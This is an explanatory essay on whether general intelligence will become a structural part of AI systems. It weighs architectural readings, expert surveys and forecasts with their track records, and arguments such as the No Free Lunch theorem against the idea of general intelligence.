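# Will general intelligence become a built-in part of AI systems? The arguments and the evidence

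## What does it mean to call general intelligence a structural component of an AI system?

General intelligence, in research on artificial intelligence (AI), means the ability to perform or learn a wide range of different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Narrow AI lacks it: a program for translating, playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins may do that one job superbly and be useless for anything else. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. The term caught on around the turn of the century among researchers who felt that their field had narrowed too far, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalled in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

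The common claim that many experts expect general intelligence to become a structural component of AI systems is too vague to check as it stands. A structural component would be a built-in part and no longer an occasional feature, but the claim leaves open which part of a system would hold the general intelligence, how many systems would need to have it, and whether it must amount to AGI or only to the sort of versatility that chatbots already have.

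### Models and systems

A model is one trained network, while a system is the whole working product, including its models, tools, memory and control code. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents for definitions of the two, and found the boundary between them blurred. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its architecture and trained parameters, and that a system consists of a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. A system can also have several models, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) allows for "one or more".

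The boundary between a model and the parts built around it can affect who is held legally responsible. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, a court convicted the developers of an application called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because the parts they had added led the model to generate that material.

A neural network is a mathematical structure of connected nodes, and its parameters are the numbers that set how strongly one node affects another. The architecture is the arrangement of nodes and layers, which engineers choose before training begins. Training then sets the parameters, usually in stages. In pretraining, the network processes a huge amount of text and adjusts its parameters to better predict missing words. Nobody has to label the text, because the missing word is the right answer. In fine-tuning,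 developers train the same network further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as accurate and polite replies to customers. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question, which normally leaves the parameters unchanged.

A model by itself only turns input into output. To look up an order or issue a refund, it needs tools, which are ordinary software it can call. An agent is a system that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, often over many steps. In its published answers to questions about EU AI law, the European Commission says that people use the word "agent" inconsistently, but that an agent will typically contain at least a general-purpose model, meaning one trained on broad data and used for many tasks.

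"Structural" means different things at different levels of an AI system. Developers can train much the same architecture into a speech transcriber or a broad assistant, depending on the data, so the assistant's generality is learned rather than designed into the architecture. But the trained model is a component of the product built around it, and in that sense the generality is built in. Two people who largely disagree can therefore both call general intelligence structural, one because products contain general-purpose models and the other because he or she thinks engineers will have to design special machinery for it.

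### One help desk, built three ways

Imagine a company that sells furniture by mail. A customer writes that her bookcase arrived with a cracked shelf and that she is moving to another city on Friday. She wants the replacement sent there and her delivery fee refunded. The company has never had a letter quite like this, which combines a damage claim, a change of address, a deadline and a refund request.

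On the **general core** reading, one general-purpose model is at the centre of the system and the other parts depend on it. The model processes the letter and the photograph of the shelf, looks up the order, applies the refund policy, works out when the warehouse must ship, and writes the reply. The database and the refund tool work as before. If the company moved into hotel bookings, it could keep the model and replace the database and the policy document.

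On the **designed general architecture** reading, engineers build generality in through purpose-made parts for functions such as memory, planning and reasoning. A memory module stores information about this customer and earlier cases. A planner generates possible sequences of steps and discards those that would miss the Friday deadline, while a reasoning module applies the refund rules. A language model may well translate between the customer's English and the internal formats, but it isn't what lets the system cope with novelty. None of the modules is specific to furniture, and the system can handle a range of tasks because of how they fit together.

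**Collective generality** means that a network of narrower systems is general although no single member is. One system sorts the incoming letters, another judges damage from photographs, and others schedule deliveries, check refund claims and draft replies. The scheduler can't process a photograph and the damage checker can't represent days of the week, but together the systems can deal with the letter. The best-known version of this idea is Eric Drexler's, which describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services.

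Real products mix the plans. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview from the engineering society IEEE, divides current research into three approaches. Some researchers scale up large pretrained models. Others wrap such models in planning loops, tools and external memory. A third group argues for explicit structure, such as symbolic reasoning or a learned model of the world. Scaling naturally fits a general core, and explicit structure fits a designed architecture. Wrapped models could fit either, depending on whether the planning loop is a few lines of code that call the model for each step or does the planning itself.

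A diagram with many agents also doesn't prove that the generality is collective. Suppose the furniture company runs five copies of one general-purpose model and instructs one copy to handle damage, another refunds, and so on. The diagram would look like a network of specialists, but each copy is a general core that could do the others' work.

### Existence, location and prevalence

People also conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that AGI will exist, that generality will be located in a particular part of the system, and that most deployed AI will contain it.

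AGI could exist without a general core. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions of AGI, from performing most economically valuable work to automating AI research. None of them mentions a part of the system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) uses human capabilities as its reference point, which also specifies how much a system must be able to do without specifying what it is made of.

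In "Levels of AGI", a widely cited grading scheme from 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind deliberately graded what an AI can do and set aside how it does it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the scheme's axes as performance, generality and autonomy. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), the DeepMind team made this choice because researchers had little insight into the mechanisms, and the team allowed that research into the inner workings of trained networks might one day change the definition. Under the current definition, a network of specialist models could qualify as AGI as easily as a single model could.

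Conversely, an ordinary chat assistant's versatility comes largely from the model, and someone who thinks the assistant is nowhere near AGI can accept this. Even someone who shares the psychologist Alison Gopnik's view that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural, could accept it if "versatility" only means doing many different tasks.

AGI could exist without being prevalent. One laboratory might have a system that is very expensive to run, while everyone else keeps using fraud detectors, route planners and spam filters. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three moments: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it reaches widely used products; and when it begins to change productivity or labour markets measurably. The gaps between them can be long. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity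 came two to four decades after its first adoption. Sarma and colleagues warn against relying on that precedent, though, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch.

If "general intelligence" means AGI, the claim that most deployed AI will contain it depends on AGI existing first. The two claims are independent only if the term means a general-purpose model of the present kind, which most products could contain even if AGI never arrived. Prevalence in this looser sense would not settle where the general intelligence is located either, because some products might have a general core while others drew on a network of specialists.

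How common generality appears to be also depends on how one counts it. Suppose a company fine-tunes a general-purpose model only to flag angry letters. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) still classes the model as general-purpose, on the grounds that such fine-tuning rarely changes the model's reliance on an internal representation that can serve many tasks. By that standard, generality will look very common very soon, but the same model is narrow AI if one classifies products by what they do for their users. The count also depends on whether one measures systems or use, since an assistant with hundreds of millions of users is still a single system.

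### The weak form that already holds

One version of the claim is already true, as European law shows. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a legal category for general-purpose models. Point 63 of the European Commission's *Article 3* text says that such a model "displays significant generality", can do many distinct tasks competently, and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". *Recital 97*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls AI models "essential components of AI systems" and adds that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised the definitions in Article 3 in July 2026 but left the one for general-purpose models unchanged.

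The Act also defines a general-purpose *system*, in a way that favours the idea of a general core. Such a system must be based on a general-purpose model and be able to serve a variety of purposes, and under Recital 100 that ability must come from the model's integration. On the plain wording, a network of specialists with no general-purpose model in it would fall outside the definition, however many purposes it served. But this is a choice of legal vocabulary, made with the products of the early 2020s in view, so it is poor evidence about what engineers will build later.

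The bar for "significant generality" is low. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of computer arithmetic) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that many operations. The Act's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ operations.

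The Commission admits that computing power is an imperfect proxy for generality. In its examples, a model trained only to transcribe speech is out of scope even at 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, and so is one that can only play chess or only model the weather. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is broad enough. So the weak form of the claim, that products now contain components able to do many different things, is true. Today's products are not enough to prove the strong form, which also requires showing that those components will reach AGI or displace specialized systems.

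### Telling the readings apart

A better test of whether a part supplies general intelligence is to swap it for a stronger or weaker one and see whether the system can handle a different range of unfamiliar requests. Removing the part and watching the system fail proves little, because systems also depend on parts that nobody would call intelligent. The furniture company's system, for example, can't issue refunds without its order database.

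If the general core reading is right, a product should handle more kinds of task as soon as its developers put in a better model, even if they leave the tools and control code unchanged, and it should cover less in every area when they put in a worse one. The reading would be less plausible if the same model covered far more kinds of task under one company's control code than under another's. Recent progress makes such results harder to interpret. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains have come increasingly from training after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. Further training changes the model's own parameters, so those gains still come from the model. Extra computing power at the time of use may mean that the model works longer on a problem, or that control code runs the model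 many times and picks the best answer, in which case some of the gain comes from the system. As a forecast, the reading would also be weaker if companies routinely removed the general-purpose model once they understood a task well enough to build a specialist for it.

A fair test of a designed general architecture would give a plain model and a system with purpose-built memory or planning the same data and computing power, then compare them on tasks that neither team of developers foresaw. According to IEEE, the abilities that critics most often say scaling alone has not supplied are persistent memory, causal reasoning, and continual learning that does not erase old skills. The case for a designed architecture would lose its main motivation if ordinary models acquired these abilities through more training, and would become much stronger if they appeared only where engineers had added a part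 for them.

A network of specialists can seem collectively general when its generality comes from somewhere else. A general-purpose model may be routing requests between the specialists, in which case the generality is in that model. Or the network may handle new kinds of request only because employees notice each gap and build another specialist to fill it, in which case much of the generality comes from the employees. A convincing case of collective generality would need specialists that each fail outside their own field, no general-purpose model among them, and success on requests that nobody planned for. The furniture company's specialists, for example, would have to get the shelf to the new address in time even though no one had written a rule for customers who are about to move.

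## What do experts expect, and how good is their record?

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask when machines will match people and rarely ask how those machines will work inside, which is what matters for the claim that general intelligence will become a built-in part of AI systems. Even on timing, the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, including answers to two questions that sound almost identical. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The other was about "full automation of labor", which arrives when, for any occupation,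 someone could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

| | Answers in 2023 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in 2022 survey | 50% date in 2016 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines better at every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 | 2061 |
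| Every occupation automatable | 774 | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 | 2136 |

### The gap between tasks and jobs

The 50% date for occupations is 69 years later than the one for tasks, even though occupations consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do a surgeon's job. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022, so one unusual sample doesn't explain it.

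Grace and colleagues write that they don't know the cause, but their questionnaire contains some possible causes. Only the people who got the tasks question were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupations question, people had to forecast when four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) would be automated, and then think of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just thought about a job that hard to automate will probably give a later date for "all occupations" than someone who is asked about "every task" without that preparation. Respondents may also see an occupation as more than the sum of its tasks. The survey can't separate these explanations because the two questions differed in all these ways at once.

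The format of the question mattered too. Half of the respondents gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three years. For machines better at every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. Grace and colleagues also tried a third method, asking people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it and extrapolating from the answers. The median projection was 19 years.

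Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 by fitting a probability curve to each respondent's three answers, averaging the curves, and finding where the average crossed 50%. So 2047 is not a date that most respondents endorsed. If half of them had been certain of 2035 and the other half certain of 2095, the average curve would have stayed at 50% for the sixty years in between, even though nobody expected anything to happen in those years.

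A journalist could therefore cite the same survey to claim either that experts expect human-level AI by mid-century or that they don't expect it this century. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind, so their answers don't necessarily show carelessness.

More importantly here, neither definition requires a general machine. A respondent who expected a separate program for every occupation could give the same date as one who expected a single model to do everything.

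### Questions about the route

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, came closer to asking about structure when it surveyed its community for a report by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and about a fifth were students.

The best-known result is about scaling, which means improving models with more computing power, data and parameters. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Respondents could give these answers without considering large language models a dead end, although people often interpret the result that way. A researcher who believes that today's models will reach AGI after one more invention,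 such as a way to keep learning after training, should answer "unlikely" because scaling alone won't be enough, but she still expects a general-purpose model at the centre of the system. The 76% could therefore disagree completely about the structure of AGI.

The question is also dated. The AAAI panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when developers had only begun to get large gains from training after pretraining and from using extra computing power when a model is run. Those methods could be classed as either scaling up a current approach or something new, so a respondent today might answer differently without having changed any other view.

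AAAI asked a question that bears more directly on architecture, namely what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require. Symbolic AI works with explicit symbols and rules, as a logic solver does, instead of learned parameters. In response, 61.8% of participants said at least 50%, including 24.8% who said at least 75%. The other 38.2% said 25% or less.

On its face this is a majority for the designed general architecture, or at least for a large designed component. There are reasons to discount it. Respondents chose which topics to answer, and only slightly more than 55% of them took the questions on reasoning. If the percentages refer to that group, the majority consists of about 160 people. Of those who took the reasoning questions, 79% said that the topic was relevant to their own research, so AAAI was largely asking specialists in reasoning whether AI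 needs more of their specialty. (The 76% on scaling may also be a share of a smaller group than the full 475.)

The term "50% symbolic" is also ambiguous. It could mean half of the code, half of the computing time or half of the credit for a correct answer. A language model that writes and runs a short program to check a sum is using a symbolic technique, but nobody had to design a reasoning module for it. Most of the same respondents did not define reasoning strictly. Only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought that it must guarantee correct results. A much larger share, 76.9%, rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important, but that view is compatible with almost any architecture.

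In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked researchers which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them pick several. Cognitive science came first, and integrated cognitive architectures, which are close to the designed general architecture, finished slightly ahead of artificial neural networks. Within a few years, neural networks dominated the field. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in language processing whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. Fewer than one in five agreed. The respondents had guessed that nearly half would, so even researchers within a field can badly misjudge their colleagues' views.

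None of these surveys included a question about whether general intelligence will become a built-in part of AI systems. AAAI's symbolic question comes closest because it concerns what a system must contain, but it covers only reasoning, not how common such systems would be. The claim that many experts expect general intelligence to become built in is therefore an inference from their answers to other questions.

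### The forecasts of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers, together with superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record). The panel's eighth round of questions ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

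This definition is closer to general intelligence than the AI Impacts ones because it requires one system to cover all the occupations. But like the other definitions, it doesn't specify how that system works internally.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

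The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 80% times 50%, or 40%, and by 2065 it is 80% times 75%, or 60%. That puts even odds somewhere in the later 2050s, although the calculation is rough because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's next round, which was about catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models.

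On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published a forecast with much earlier dates. The small group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, whose definition of AGI also leaves out physical work, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives this century.

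The group changed its mind mainly because of a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the probability of such a speed-up by November 2026 was under 4% in even the most aggressive of their models.

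They then extrapolated in several ways. A straight-line projection of recent progress in "research taste", roughly the skill of choosing good experiments, gives the second half of 2027. Projecting employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. In the group's main model, the runs that match METR's estimate have a median of February 2027. These results aren't fully independent, because METR's estimate and another input, a chart of how much research work AI has automated, both concern Anthropic. If progress there is unusual, or if METR's figure is near the bottom of its range, several of the methods will be wrong together.

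The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered half a year before METR's report, so some of its members may also have changed their forecasts since. Timing can't explain the whole difference between the two groups, because Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, was already giving a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The groups are also forecasting different things. The panel's AGI must be on sale at a tolerable price, while a superhuman AI researcher might exist only inside one laboratory, so its existence wouldn't show what most deployed AI contains.

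### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the quotation, but such optimism was common at the time. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected nearly a hundred dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those of forecasts that had already failed.

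Recent surveys partly fit the pattern. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the date by which machines had a 50% chance of being better than humans at every task was 24 years away, and in 2026 the panel's conditional median for AGI was also 24 years away. But in the 2016 AI Impacts survey it was 45 years away. Grace and colleagues report that the date moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey, which followed the launch of ChatGPT. Respondents were apparently reacting to what they had just seen, which is sensible but means they hadn't foreseen it.

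Prominent individuals have done no better. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth prediction, that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, came true in 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample, and a prediction that comes true a year late still counts as a miss. It is suggestive, though, that the correct prediction concerned a test with a definite score, while most of the misses were broad claims about the world.

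A larger survey supports the same conclusion. It collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group, later compared their median answers with what happened.

| Subject of the forecast | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
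| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55%, soon 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters were close on mathematics and machine learning, somewhat too high on software faults and too low on cybersecurity. They were much less accurate about outcomes outside the tests, such as revenue. The survey caused part of the revenue error by giving respondents an outdated starting figure. But Epoch AI calculates that even with the correct figure and the fastest growth that many respondents assumed, the forecast would have been about $19 billion.

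Most of these forecasters were early in their careers, and half expected machines to be better than people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical researchers. Those who expected AGI soon and those who expected a longer wait forecast about equally well. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance, so the results don't show which group understands AI better. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about how much those scores reveal about progress towards it.

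The AI Futures Project has graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) concluded in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while AI systems' scores on fixing software bugs were well behind it.

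AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than lose the AI. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario they had graded too fast in February. The two comparisons use different measures, so they can both be right. Few groups publish their errors this openly, and this group's errors suggest that its dates can be off by years in either direction.

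### Task length as a yardstick

Many of these forecasts rely on a measure that METR calls the time horizon. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people needed. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model an 80% chance of success. A model with an 80% horizon of three hours would succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, though the model itself may take more or less time.

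The Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. According to the institute, the forecasters had expected the horizon to roughly double over eight months, but it doubled in less than three weeks.

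The experts' longer-range forecast now looks slow as well. Their median date for an eight-hour horizon was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes less than one and a half doublings, so progress would have to slow abruptly for that to take until 2030. At least on this measure, experts have recently expected too little progress, which is the opposite of the error in the story about Minsky.

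A model's time horizon can grow without its abilities becoming broader, however. A model could handle week-long programming projects and still be useless at, for example, running a kitchen, in which case its time horizon would not show whether it was general. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They add that people strongly disagree about how sharply the trend should bend upwards, which can change the forecast dramatically. They have since turned to other measures, including revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. The update also regraded *AI 2027* and found that reality was moving about 70–90% as fast as it had forecast.

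### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had a 15% response rate among people with working email addresses. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the average person on the list, which would matter if senior researchers had different views. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to opinions on whether advanced AI would be disastrous. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether seniority affects opinions on when advanced AI will arrive or how it will be built. Where people had studied made more difference. Respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to be better than humans at every task significantly sooner than those with one from North America.

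"Expert" also means different things in different surveys. In an earlier round of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) counted 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists and 97, the largest group, worked at policy think tanks. That mix is reasonable for asking when AI will be able to do most office work, since economists know things about office work that programmers don't. But if the question were whether a system's generality will come from a general-purpose model or a planning module, most of the panel would be well informed but outside their own field.

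Hardly anyone will face consequences for being wrong about 2047. AI Impacts paid respondents $50 regardless of their answers. Other incentives may bias people's forecasts without their noticing. The head of an AI company can raise money more easily if AGI seems near, and two of the failed forecasts in the ledger came from Musk and Altman, who run such companies. An academic who works on symbolic reasoning and can't afford to train a large model has reason to hope that scaling will fall short. The AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow down, and an early date makes its case more urgent. None of this shows that any of them is wrong, but it does mean that surveys of academics and company employees could find different majority views for reasons that have little to do with AI.

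### What "many experts expect" can support

Many experts expect AI to outperform people at most non-physical work within this century. Rewording the question can shift their predicted dates by decades, so a writer who gives a date should also give the definition used and the exact question asked.

Expert opinion is much less helpful on whether general intelligence will be a "built-in part" of AI systems. The AAAI answers lean towards the view that current methods need an addition, perhaps a substantial symbolic one, which at face value favours a designed architecture over a model that keeps growing. But the sample was small and included many people who work on reasoning, and a decade earlier Müller and Bostrom's respondents had ranked designed architectures slightly above neural networks, which later proved more successful. Researchers may well be better at predicting next year's test scores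 than which kind of system will achieve them. On this question, how developers build their systems and how well those systems perform should count for more than expert surveys.

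## Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

If general intelligence doesn't exist, nobody can build it into an AI system. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in late 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. In February 2026, he and three co-authors set out the full argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026).

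### The case that all intelligence is specialised

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that humans, the usual example of general intelligence, call themselves general because they judge breadth by the tasks they happen to be good at. Evolution fitted humans for survival in the physical world, so walking and seeing feel effortless to us although they are very hard for computers. Chess feels hard to us, but computers found it much easier. This mismatch is known as Moravec's paradox.

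Goldfeder and colleagues use chess to answer the objection that people can train themselves to do almost anything. They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best player in history, would lose to a program that isn't especially hard to write, so he is good at chess only by human standards. LeCun's explanation on the podcast was that people don't have enough memory to search through the tree of possible moves.

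The chess example is weaker evidence against human generality than it seems, because it shows that humans play chess poorly compared with machines, while generality is about how many different things someone can learn. Humans did not evolve to play chess, yet they can learn the rules in an afternoon and take up bridge the next day. Carlsen's defeat is what one would expect if humans can learn many different things but are not very good at searching through sequences of moves.

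The argument about machines starts from limited resources. If a system divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the share for each approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks should outperform it on those. Goldfeder and colleagues find the same pattern in biology, where an organism suited to many environments is rarely the best adapted to any one, and in markets, where competition eliminates firms that perform too poorly.

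Goldfeder and colleagues also point to negative transfer in machine learning. Learning one task can improve performance on another, which is called transfer. But when two tasks would push the same parameters in opposite directions, training on both can make performance worse, which is negative transfer. Some large models reduce this problem by sending each input through only some of their parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this as a tacit admission that even "general" models work by specialising internally. They predict that no AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry will match a protein specialist at proteins unless it specialises internally in this way. Only head-to-head comparisons can test this prediction.

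Dividing by infinity proves little, however, because nobody needs a system that does infinitely many unrelated things. For a long but finite list of tasks, the resources needed depend on how much the tasks have in common. The furniture company's model has to learn English only once to handle letters about both cracked shelves and late refunds. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure. So the resource argument depends on how often learning one task helps with another and how often it hurts, which has to be measured.

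They propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires a new skill. They prefer this to testing finished skills because the list of possible skills is endless.

But the list of skills a system might *learn* never ends either. Suppose one system learns to handle hotel bookings in an hour and to judge furniture damage in a week, while another does the reverse. Which of them adapts faster depends on how much weight each task gets. Goldfeder and colleagues restrict the measure to tasks with "utility" but don't define the word, so they still need the weighting of tasks they had hoped to avoid.

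### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem. Under this theorem, every learning algorithm has the same average performance on cases outside its training data when all possible problems are counted equally. A similar theorem covers algorithms that search for the best solution to a problem.

A small example shows why. The furniture company has sold three identical bookcases. It knows whether the first two customers kept theirs and wants to predict whether the third will. One algorithm predicts that the third customer will do the same as the second, and the other predicts the opposite. Each of the three customers either keeps the bookcase or doesn't, so there are eight possible worlds.

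| First customer | Second | Third | "Same as the second" | "Opposite of the second" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps | keeps | keeps | right | wrong |
| keeps | keeps | returns | wrong | right |
| keeps | returns | keeps | wrong | right |
| keeps | returns | returns | right | wrong |
| returns | keeps | keeps | right | wrong |
| returns | keeps | returns | wrong | right |
| returns | returns | keeps | wrong | right |
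| returns | returns | returns | right | wrong |

Each algorithm is right in four worlds out of eight. A cleverer algorithm would do no better, because whatever the first two customers do, the third keeps the bookcase in one of the worlds that fit and returns it in the other. More data wouldn't help either, because even after a million customers, the next would keep the bookcase in half of the worlds that fit the record and return it in the other half.

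Learning from experience which algorithm to trust is also a learning problem, so it faces the same difficulty. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed rule for turning one number into another, and each day a test kills every creature whose rule gives the wrong answer. If all possible rules are equally common at the start, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Evolution can produce good learners only if some rules are more common than others from the beginning. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry provided this initial bias, because simple mechanisms form by accident more often than complicated ones.

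The theorem applies in practice only if real problems are spread evenly over all the possibilities, and nobody seriously thinks they are. David Wolpert, who proved the first of these theorems, treats the even spread as a mathematical tool and explicitly doesn't recommend believing it. In Wolpert (2020), *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, he explains that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is used on.

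Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition under which all search algorithms perform equally well on average. Every problem in the set must be equally likely, and shuffling the values of any problem among its inputs must produce a problem that is also in the set. If the problems were maps to be searched for their highest point, the set would have to include, for every real landscape, all the versions with its heights scattered at random. Real landscapes have slopes, so walking uphill is a sensible way to search them. Igel and Toussaint report that the kinds of problem people face in practice are unlikely to meet the condition.

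Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, identify low Kolmogorov complexity as a kind of structure that real problems share. The Kolmogorov complexity of a dataset is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them, while a long run of coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Nearly all possible datasets are as hard to compress as the coin tosses, but the real datasets that Goldblum and colleagues examined could be compressed a great deal.

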